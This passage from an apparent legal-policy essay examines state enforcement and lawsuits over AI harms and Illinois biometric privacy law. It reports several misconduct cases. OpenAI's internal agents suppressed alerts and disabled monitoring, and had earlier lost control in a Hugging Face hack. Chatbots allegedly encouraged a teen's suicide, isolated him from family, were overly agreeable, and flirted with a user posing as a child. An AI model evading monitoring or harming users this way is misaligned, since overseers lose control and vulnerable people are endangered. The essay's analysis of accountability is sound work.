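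The attorney general can demand documents and answers before suing, while private plaintiffs have to rely on public information until the court process gives them access to the defendant's records. The attorney general's office used this power to get the figure of more than 80 losses of control from OpenAI, but the state complained about the rest of OpenAI's answers. With a subpoena, the state gets only what the company hands over unless a judge orders it to produce more, and the state has to know enough to ask for the right logs.

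Enforcing these laws takes technical staff. In late 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease and colleagues. His office can also put many lawyers on one case, and the complaint against OpenAI lists eight below his name. New York has put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has some experience judging technical safeguards because it has supervised cybersecurity at banks and insurers since 2017. But in New York only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and in California incident reports go to an emergency office while the attorney general brings the cases. In both states, the staff who learn about a problem therefore have to pass it on to the lawyers who can act on it.

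The advocacy groups can hire experts too, and their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, is a former attorney general of New Jersey. Outside researchers probably know more about how AI agents misbehave than any state office does. But they lack access to the developers' systems, and a lawsuit gives them that access only if the case reaches discovery.

### What OpenAI changed, and when

OpenAI made some of its changes before SB 53 took effect. In October 2025 the company needed Bonta's approval, in practice, to restructure, because a charity controlled it and the attorney general supervises charities. After investigating for about a year and a half, Bonta announced that he had secured concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). He had unusual leverage then because he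 could have sued to block a deal worth far more to OpenAI than any fine. Yet the Hugging Face hack happened nine months later, and the state now alleges that the company put growth and speed ahead of safety.

OpenAI made a second group of changes after the hack but before either lawsuit. By late August it was rewriting its safety rules because of the incident, as Constantin reported, and had asked for the amendments to SB 53. On the day Bonta sued, Pusateri said that since July the company had also published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals, according to Boone.

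Nothing on OpenAI's list, therefore, was a response to a filed suit. The threat of one may still have mattered, because OpenAI knew for part of this period that the state was investigating. But it had plenty of other reasons to act. The hack had embarrassed it in front of its customers, members of Congress were demanding records, and a reputation for accidentally attacking others would hurt a company that sells cybersecurity tools. One company and one incident are not enough to separate these causes. The two suits were only weeks old in early December, too recent for a court to have ordered any lasting change.

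It is also hard to tell whether the changes reduced the risk. In October, three months after the hack, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The company found this serious weakness itself, perhaps because it had started to look harder, so a rise in known incidents would not show that its systems had become less safe. None of the three state laws requires OpenAI to let outside testers check whether an agent could still escape from its test environment.

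## Lawsuits over harm from AI chatbots

Families who blame a chatbot for a death or a breakdown can sue under ordinary liability law, mostly product liability and negligence, without waiting for an attorney general to act. Since October 2024, dozens of people have sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, or OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Both companies changed their products, twice on the day a suit was filed, but regulators and legislators were also pressing them during those months. The few outside tests of the changes have had discouraging results.

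### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, some of them sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that hers was the first such suit against an AI company in the United States.

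The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge ruling on such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She rejected, at least for now, two defences that could have ended almost any suit of this kind.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protects its users' right to receive what its chatbots write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech has to express something, and that the defendants had not explained why a language model's strings of words do.

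The other defence was that the app is a service. Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, covers only products. Conway split the question. She treated the app as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks or the human mannerisms of its characters, but not so far as they arose from the ideas and words inside it. (The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, avoid this debate by naming software as a product.)

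In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argues that a missing age check cannot be a defect, since the Constitution bars the government from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened the second argument five weeks after the ruling, when it upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, although that decision concerned only sexual material. Goldman's first argument is persuasive for the human mannerisms, which consist largely of what the characters write. It is less convincing for age checks, which a company can add without changing the conversations.

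In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, so no appeals court ruled on the matter. The terms were not immediately available, Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They had found long ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they mainly argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms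 of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits followed on 6 November 2025. One concerns Zane Shamblin, who was 23 when he died. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that his family blames the upgrade to GPT-4o, a version that many users found excessively agreeable. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts cases from different counties before one judge, so the plaintiffs don't have to fight separately over the same documents. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

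### Did the suits cause the product changes?

| Date | Suits and public action | Product changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI and Google | Character.AI announces a suicide hotline pop-up and tighter limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI; the Texas attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
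| May 2025 | Judge Conway lets Garcia's case proceed | – |
| August 2025 | 44 attorneys general warn AI companies about harm to children (25th); the Raines sue OpenAI (26th) | OpenAI promises parental controls (26th) |
| September 2025 | California's and Delaware's attorneys general write to OpenAI (5th); the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands information from seven companies (11th) | OpenAI launches parental controls (29th) |
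| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243 on companion chatbots (13th); senators propose banning AI companions for minors (28th) | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s (29th) |
| November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI (6th) | Character.AI's limit takes full effect (25th) |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI and Google agree to settle five cases | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages |
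| February 2026 | A court coordinates twelve suits against OpenAI | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| June 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI | – |
| October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI; Character.AI files for bankruptcy | – |

eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* notes that Character.AI made its first changes on the day Garcia sued. Sewell had died eight months earlier, so the company could have prepared them before the suit, but the suit probably determined when it announced them. The teen model came in December, within days of the Texas suit. According to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), the company said it had developed the model in the previous month, so the work probably began after Garcia's suit but before the one in Texas.

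OpenAI's parental controls are the clearest example of a change that a lawsuit may have triggered. The company promised them on the day the Raines sued, before the FTC's inquiry and before California and Delaware wrote to it. The 44 attorneys general had sent their letter only a day earlier. But the suit coincided with front-page coverage of Adam's death, and the bad publicity may have mattered as much as the legal claim.

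The ban on open-ended chats for minors is much harder to credit to the courts. It came a year after Garcia sued, but only seven weeks after the FTC's demand and 16 days after the governor signed SB 243. As Futurism pointed out, the company's explanation mentioned news reports and questions from regulators but not the lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence, because a company with several suits pending has good reason not to link them to a safety change. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, writes that Meta also announced new parental controls that autumn, after Reuters reported on its internal chatbot guidelines. None of the suits in the table named Meta, so press and political pressure can apparently produce such changes without a lawsuit.

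The suits may also have worked indirectly, by prompting regulators to act. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* credits high-profile cases like those against Character.AI for chatbot bills in seven states in 2025. The Center is a campaign group that backed the litigation, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the order of events is consistent with it. The suits very likely sped up the early changes at both companies and were probably one of several causes of the ban.

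### Do the safeguards work?

Journalists at Futurism tested Character.AI's hotline pop-up on several chatbots with suicide themes. The pop-up rarely appeared, even when they stated an urgent intention to die, and the results had hardly improved weeks later. In October 2025, a year after Character.AI promised stronger protection for minors, a reporter for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism told a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that she was a child. The chatbot kept flirting with her, as Nolan also reports.

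OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link accounts with a teenager, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. A Washington Post columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. OpenAI also began sending conversations that show distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it considers more reliable at following safety rules. In October 2025 the company reported that an update had cut unsatisfactory answers in mental health conversations by 65 to 80 percent.

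In an outside test that month, however, GPT-5 gave more harmful answers than the older GPT-4o. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, gave both models 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52. The test used OpenAI's interface for programmers, so it missed any protections built into the ChatGPT app, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect the latest changes.

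None of these tests measures whether fewer people come to harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which at 800 million users comes to 1.2 million people a week. Nobody outside OpenAI can track what happened to them. At least when Futurism tried it, the pop-up came close to paper compliance. The ban on open-ended chats should reduce the risk to minors more, if the company that imposed it can tell which users are minors.

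### Why a chat log makes a suit possible

A plaintiff has to show that a particular defendant's conduct caused a particular injury. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot with 10 million users raises their yearly risk of suicide from 10 to 11 in 100,000. There would be 1,100 deaths a year instead of 1,000. The chatbot would have caused 100 of them, but any one family could show only a 9 percent chance that it caused their relative's death, and a civil court generally requires more than 50 percent.

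A chat log records what the user wrote and what the chatbot answered, often up to the last minutes, in words a jury can understand without an expert. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died after three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT, could report that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). The log gives the family enough to start a case, but it doesn't prove that the conversations caused the death, and OpenAI can still point to an earlier illness or to its own warnings.

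The causal link between a chatbot and the harm is weaker when another person's decision comes between the chatbot and the victim. One woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has responded that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Someone who fears that a future model will help build a weapon is in an even worse position, because they have no injury or chat log to cite and therefore lack standing to sue.

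### What plaintiffs learn through discovery

Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents, answer written questions and let witnesses testify under oath. A judge can penalise a company that refuses. Defendants usually try to end a case before discovery becomes expensive, which is why Judge Conway's refusal to dismiss the case mattered.

Her focus on design also affects what plaintiffs can ask for. To prove a design defect, they need to know which alternatives the company considered, what its tests found and why it released the product anyway. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, warns that a company that eventually wins may still face extensive discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. The frontier safety laws largely leave developers to summarise this kind of information themselves.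 A private plaintiff with a good case can therefore obtain records that a state office might not know to ask for. Plaintiffs' lawyers can also pay for technical experts out of what they expect to win, whereas an attorney general depends on a budget.

The public learns much less from these lawsuits than the lawyers do. Garcia testified that her lawyers had read her son's final messages but that she had not been allowed to, because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. Her settlement then ended the case before a trial could make more of the company's records public. Settling may be right for a grieving family, but it leaves regulators and other developers without the information the suit had begun to uncover.

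Discovery also lets defendants request private information from plaintiffs. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, along with photographs and eulogies. Some families will decide not to sue rather than face such requests.

### California's SB 243

SB 243 is unusual among AI laws because it includes a private right of action. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and,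 by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The $1,000 matters for lesser injuries that nobody would otherwise take to court, but it adds nothing after a death, where actual damages are far larger.

The law also makes a case easier to prove, because a plaintiff can point to a missing protocol and does not have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. But an operator can meet most of these duties with a published document, a pop-up and a timer, which encourages some compliance that is only on paper. The extra duties for minors also depend on what the operator knows about a user's age, so a company that never checks ages may owe those duties to fewer children than one that does.

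The deaths in the Garcia and Raine cases came before SB 243, so those suits rely on older law. Newer suits also rely on older law. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, listed product liability, negligence, invasion of privacy and wrongful death among the claims in three suits it filed against OpenAI in October, but did not list SB 243. One likely reason is that OpenAI could dispute whether ChatGPT, a general assistant, counts as a companion chatbot.

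From July 2027, operators will have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number rises when more users are in danger and also when operators get better at noticing them.

### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of deceptive and unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, and seeks an injunction. It lists suicides and mass shootings, as well as harms that no family could easily sue over, such as users' loss of critical thinking. Under its consumer protection law, Florida can argue that OpenAI told parents the product was safe when it was not, without having to prove that ChatGPT caused any one death.

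Eight more states filed suits in October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share lawyers and that their complaints share long identical passages. Sharing lawyers lets small offices cheaply obtain technical capacity that none of them could afford alone. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which California also challenged a month later.

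The states can therefore sue over harms spread across many people and ask for changes that protect everyone, while the families have better evidence of what happened to one person. The states also sued late. Florida filed its suit 19 months after Garcia, after both companies had made most of the changes in the table. Investigations and letters reached the companies much sooner than the states' suits did.

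### Do suits reward age gates instead of safer design?

Critics object that lawsuits give companies a reason to exclude the users most likely to generate claims and leave the product as it is. Suppose a chatbot company expects to pay $10 million a year in claims, $8 million of it to the families of minors. An age gate that costs $2 million would eliminate the $8 million. Redesigning the chatbot to flatter users less and encourage less dependence would cost $5 million in lost subscriptions and cut all claims by 70 percent, saving $7 million. The age gate costs less and saves more, so the company would choose it first. The redesign would then save only $1.4 million a year, 70 percent of the remaining $2 million, and the company would have no financial reason to make it.

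Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law and one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, has made a version of this objection. She said that Character.AI's ban on open-ended teen chats "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because adults are susceptible too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Matthew Bergman, who represents some of the same families, praised the ban and said he had never before seen a company take responsibility in this way in 30 years of litigation.

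Disclaimers take even less work. Under the Florida law that Conway applied, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the plaintiff never read the product's warning, so a company can protect itself from that claim with text that most users skip. Suits over deception have a similar weakness. Florida complains that OpenAI's advertisements do not disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong, and a line of small print would resolve that complaint without making ChatGPT more accurate.

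The plaintiffs reply that this is why they attack the design itself. A warning does not automatically defeat a design-defect claim, and neither does an age gate if the injured person is an adult. Jain predicted in 2025 that the next wave of suits would concern adults, and two of the three suits her organisation announced in October 2026 concern users who allege months of psychological manipulation that ended in psychosis. In the example, if adults' claims rose from $2 million to $10 million a year, the redesign would save $7 million and cost $5 million, so the company would make it.

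The record so far mostly supports the critics. Most of the changes in the table are gates, alerts and pop-ups. The main exceptions are Character.AI's separate teen model, OpenAI's work on how its models respond to distress, and its removal of GPT-4o, which is central to many of the suits. OpenAI said it removed the model because few people still used it. An age gate also does more good than the critics allow when it keeps children away from a product that is bad for them. Garcia objected to Character.AI's gate because nobody outside the company could see how it would work.

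### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, along with possible liabilities from litigation and the demands of regulators. The costs alone would have been hard to survive. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Those figures come from its chief executive, as reported by 404 Media and cited in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). In August 2026 the company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

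A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against a company, and people with injury claims are normally paid alongside other unsecured creditors, after any lender that holds collateral. In early December a buyer won Character.ai's platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. That would cover less than two-thirds of $50 million in debts. Disney has agreed to pay another $20 million to license the company's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), although Law360 describes the same sum as an opening bid for the assets. Even if the two sums are separate, they barely exceed $50 million before the costs of the bankruptcy, so a family awarded $30 million in damages would probably collect only a fraction of it.

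Character.AI is an example of the judgment-proof problem. It was losing money every month well before it filed, so the threat of a very large judgment probably gave it little extra reason for caution. OpenAI, by contrast, is worth over $850 billion according to Florida's complaint, so it could pay for a great many individual injuries.

Plaintiffs can get around the problem if a richer company helped build the product. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying technology and computing power, and that it rehired the founders in a deal that left "a shell of a company" behind. Conway allowed her to proceed with claims that Google was liable as a component maker and for knowingly assisting Character.AI. Google then joined the settlement nine months before Character.AI went bankrupt. Goldman warns that the same reasoning could expose any developer that lets others build on its model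 to liability, and that developers might respond by refusing to share their models. They might also check more carefully how customers use their models, which would improve safety.

The bankruptcy also gave public enforcers a chance to act. Two days after the filing, dozens of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy, and reserved the right to object. A buyer in bankruptcy can often take over a business free of its old debts, including injury claims, but people will keep using the platform under its new owner. Conditions on the sale could protect those users, which damages from the old company can no longer do.

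## Biometric privacy in Illinois, Texas and Washington

A bankruptcy led to the first US state law on biometric data, meaning body measurements that can identify someone, such as fingerprints or face geometry. Pay By Touch, which let Illinois shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt in 2007, and a court let it sell its fingerprint database. The legislature responded in 2008 with the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). According to *BIPA's Devastating Effects on Illinois Businesses*, a paper by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, the act passed the state house 113 to 0 without debate. Texas followed in 2009 and Washington in 2017. Illinois lets individuals sue, while the other two states leave enforcement to the attorney general, so comparing the three gives a rough test of the two designs.

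### What the three laws require

| | Illinois (2008) | Texas (2009) | Washington (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before collecting data | Written notice and a written release | Notice and consent, in any form | Notice, consent, or a way to stop later commercial use |
| Deletion | When the purpose ends, or within three years of the last contact | Within a year after the purpose ends | When no longer reasonably necessary |
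| Who can sue | Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if higher | Up to $25,000 | Up to $7,500 |

The laws differ in what they cover as well as in how they are enforced. Washington's excludes data generated from photographs, so it may not cover the photo-tagging software behind the biggest cases in the other two states. Washington's lack of cases could therefore be due to this exclusion, to how the law is enforced, or to something else. In 2023 the state passed a second law, the My Health My Data Act, which treats biometric data as health data and lets people sue if a violation injures their business or property.

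### Years of silence, then very large payments

| Date | Illinois | Texas and Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008–2014 | BIPA passes; almost no suits | Texas passes its law; no cases |
| 2015 | First major suits, including one against Facebook | No cases |
| 2017 | – | Washington passes its law |
| January 2019 | State supreme court rules that plaintiffs need not show further harm | No cases |
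| February 2021 | Court approves Facebook's $650 million settlement | No cases |
| 2022 | TikTok settles for $92 million; a jury awards $228 million against the railway BNSF | Texas sues Meta (February) and Google (October) |
| February 2023 | State supreme court rules that every scan is a violation | – |
| 2024 | BNSF settles for $75 million; legislature limits damages (August) | Texas settles with Meta for $1.4 billion (July) |
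| May 2025 | – | Texas settles with Google for $1.375 billion |
| April 2026 | Federal appeals court applies the new limit to pending cases | – |

Illinois residents could sue under the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) from the start, but for a decade it was unclear whether they had to show any harm beyond the missing consent. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that a violation of their rights under the act was enough, in a case about a 14-year-old whose fingerprints the Six Flags amusement park had scanned for a season pass. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) counts 12 federal BIPA cases in 2018 and 173 in 2020. The act's duties and damages had not changed in between, so easier access to the courts very probably explains most of the increase. The increase shows how lawyers responded, but not how many companies started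 asking for consent.

Texas took nearly 13 years to file its first case. In 2023, The Record's *Why an Illinois law is at the center of Congress' debate* counted only two cases by Texas and Washington combined, both brought by Texas. But those two cases led to settlements worth $2.775 billion, about three times the $900 million that Harger (2023), in *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, added up from eight Illinois settlements with consumers. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the Google settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing. The Texas money goes to the state, whereas roughly 1.6 million Facebook users in Illinois received about $400 each.

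Public enforcement can evidently be severe once it starts, but Texas had help. It sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the same photo-tagging feature as the Illinois case, a year after that case settled and after private lawyers had spent six years on it. Texas also hired outside law firms. Biometric cases need less technical capacity than a frontier safety case would, because the enforcer mainly has to show that the software measured a face without consent.

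### Which changes reduced data collection

Facebook made the biggest change. Its software had built a template, a numerical description of a face, for each user it could recognise in photos. The Illinois settlement required the company to switch face recognition off by default and to delete class members' templates unless they separately consented. In November 2021 Facebook went much further, shutting the system down worldwide and announcing that it would delete more than a billion templates. It described the shutdown as part of a company-wide move to limit face recognition, and it was under political pressure that autumn for other reasons. The Illinois suit was probably still a major cause, but Texas's case cannot have been, because the state sued three months later.

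Companies also withheld features from particular states. Harger reports that Google removed the "familiar faces" feature of its Nest cameras for Illinois residents. In 2018 Google did not offer an app feature that matched selfies to paintings in Illinois or Texas, even though Texas had never brought a case. Meta returned to face recognition in late 2024 to catch scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces, but it left out the same two states. Amazon's Ring also excluded them from a doorbell feature in 2025. As far as is known, none of these exclusions covered Washington.

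The Texas law therefore had some deterrent effect before anyone enforced it, perhaps because companies with millions of users feared penalties of $25,000 per violation. The effect was uneven, since Google withheld the painting app but, according to the state's later suit, kept collecting Texans' face and voice data through other products.

Withholding features reduces the collection of biometric data. Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Facebook, told The Record that it leaves Illinois residents worse off, without technology that would help keep them safe. His point is reasonable for the owner of a doorbell camera, who might happily consent to being scanned. But the camera also scans visitors and delivery workers who never agreed to it, and BIPA protects them too.

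Other changes mostly consisted of adding a consent form. In May 2022, three months after Texas sued it, Meta switched off some camera filters and avatars in Texas and Illinois. Meta said these features did not use face recognition, and it soon restored them with a prompt asking users for consent.

Employers did much the same. A plaintiff who sued White Castle, a restaurant chain, said it scanned workers' fingerprints for about ten years while BIPA was in force before asking for their consent in 2018. An Illinois manufacturers' association gives its members a compliance checklist in *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. Most of the items are paperwork: a published policy, a notice, a signed release, and a review of insurance and supplier contracts. Only the advice to delete data, limit access to it and not sell it would change how a company handles fingerprints.

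BIPA lets an employer make the release a condition of employment, so a worker's signature is weaker evidence of consent than a consumer's. Workers can learn from the form what data the company collects and when it will delete that data, but the form rarely stops the collection.

Some companies may avoid the law by never holding the data. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. That gives developers a reason to keep face templates on the user's device, where a breach of the company's servers cannot expose them. Storing data on the device is not a reliable defence, though. In June 2026 a judge let a class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app go ahead, as Bilyk (2026) reports in *Apple can’t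 shake huge class action over Photos face scans*.

All of this evidence concerns the collection of biometric data. The Illinois legislature wanted to protect people from theft and misuse of data they can never change, but none of the studies of BIPA measures whether theft or misuse fell.

### Who the plaintiffs sued

Fensom and colleagues classified 909 federal cases filed between January 2015 and September 2024. Workers brought 58 percent of them and consumers 42 percent. Workers' cases typically concerned fingerprint scanners that record when staff arrive and leave. Face geometry was involved in 84 percent of consumer cases, often through apps that let shoppers try on glasses or make-up.

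Manufacturing and retail together account for 44 percent of the cases. But 100 of the 240 manufacturing cases fall under computer equipment, and most of those targeted suppliers of biometric technology. One of these suppliers, the time-clock company Kronos, settled for $15.3 million in 2022. Under a private right of action, people can thus sue the company that builds a system as well as the business that uses it, although courts have disagreed about how far a supplier's liability extends. Future cases may involve AI developers directly. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* describes a proposed class action over photos that users uploaded to a chatbot for editing.

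The study leaves out state courts, where most time-clock cases stay. Harger found 296 federal and 381 state cases and put the share about timekeeping at 88 percent. Her figures are slightly inconsistent, since she also identifies 121 distinct consumer cases, or 18 percent of the total, which would leave at most 82 percent for timekeeping. By either figure, employees have brought most of the suits under a law that legislators passed to protect shoppers.

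### The case that private suits go too far

Most of the numbers in this debate come from people with a stake in it. Harger wrote for the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose corporate backers have included Google and Meta. Goldberg and Hansen wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, which argues against private suits over AI, for a think tank. Both work at a law firm that defends companies, and they take their main figures from Harger. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another critic of private suits, has received money from Facebook, Google and Clearview AI, according to The Record. Duane Morris, whose yearly count of filings is widely cited, defends companies against class actions. Fensom and colleagues work at Analysis Group, a consultancy that supplies expert witnesses. The law's defenders also have a stake. The American Civil Liberties Union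 (ACLU) has sued under BIPA, and its partner in that suit was Edelson, one of four law firms that Harger says each made more than $30 million from consumer settlements.

Critics complain most often about lawyers' fees. In the eight consumer settlements, Harger found an average of $11.5 million per law firm per case and $506 per person. But this compares one firm with one claimant. If a company settles for $30 million, the lawyers take 30 percent, and 40,000 people share the rest, then the lawyers get $9 million and each person gets $525. That is a ratio of about 17,000 to one, but the claimants as a group get $21 million, more than twice as much as the lawyers. The average cap on fees in Harger's data is also 30 percent, and Facebook's was 20 percent.

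Deterrence depends on how much the company pays, not on who receives the money. But lawyers' fees can still work against clients, because lawyers earn a share of money but not of a change in conduct, so they may settle for cash when an injunction would help their clients more. Some settlements are hard to defend on any view, such as one Littler lists that paid class members $7 each and their lawyers $2.36 million.

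The time-clock cases raise the question of whether the law punishes harmless conduct. Researchers at the University of Bologna showed in 2007 that they could rebuild usable fingerprint images from standard templates. Littler argues that a modern scanner stores only an encrypted string of numbers, from which it is "virtually impossible" to recover a fingerprint. That is too strong as a general claim, but encryption makes recovery much harder, so a well-run time clock probably poses little risk. Workers may still have a better claim to protection than consumers, because they usually cannot refuse the scan without risking their jobs.

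The strongest complaint concerned the size of the damages. In the first BIPA trial, a jury found that BNSF had taken fingerprints from 45,600 truck drivers without proper consent. At $5,000 per driver, the damages came to $228 million. The state's supreme court then made the possible totals far larger by holding, in the 2023 White Castle case, that a company violates the act with every scan. White Castle estimated it could owe $17 billion to 9,500 current and former workers. One plaintiff who had scanned his finger about 1,500 times could have claimed $7.5 million, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

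A dissenting judge pointed out that a company that sold someone's fingerprint once would owe $5,000, while an employer that innocently used a fingerprint time clock could owe a single worker hundreds of times more. This reverses Stigler's rule that penalties should rise with the seriousness of the offence. The law's defenders can reply that no company ever paid such a sum. The same ruling said that damages were discretionary and should not destroy a business, and BNSF settled for about $1,640 per driver. But the threat of such large damages can be enough to make a company settle a weak claim.

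### The 2024 amendment and the fall in filings

The legislature responded in August 2024 by making repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation with one recovery. Under that rule, White Castle would owe at most $47.5 million, or $9.5 million if it was merely negligent. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports. Illinois state courts do not have to follow that ruling, but experts expect it to lower settlements, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

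Duane Morris' *DMCAR Trend #4* counts 362 BIPA suits in 2022, 417 in 2023, 427 in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a 65 percent drop in one year. The manufacturers' association credits the amendment, which it lobbied for. Duane Morris suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers found other privacy statutes with more generous damages. A third possibility, and the only one that would mean the law had worked, is that many employers had added consent forms by then, which left fewer violations to sue over. The timing favours the amendment, but these counts aren't enough to distinguish between the three explanations.

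The lower damages should still be enough to make employers use a consent form. If a firm with 50 workers has a 10 percent chance of being sued, its expected cost of having no forms is at least $5,000 (0.1 × 50 × $1,000), much more than the cost of a notice and 50 signatures. The per-scan rule multiplied the penalty by hundreds, but small employers should have had enough reason to comply without it, so the amendment probably gave up little useful deterrence against them.

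Goldberg and Hansen would go further and leave enforcement to attorneys general, who investigate before they sue and can reserve penalties for companies acting in bad faith. The record in Texas and Washington is a serious objection. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Record that state offices with a privacy team usually have only a couple of lawyers on it. Chad Marlow of the ACLU called the two states' laws "barely worth the paper they're written on". He was wrong about Texas, which has since won settlements from Meta and Google, but a small or medium-sized company there still has little reason to expect enforcement. Private lawsuits in Illinois, by contrast, have targeted almost any kind of business that uses a biometric scanner.

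### Clearview AI in the American courts

Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, uses AI to turn the faces into templates, and sells searches of the resulting database. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to where they appeared. After The New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, private plaintiffs and public authorities pursued it for the same conduct. Neither Texas nor Washington had sued it by 2023.

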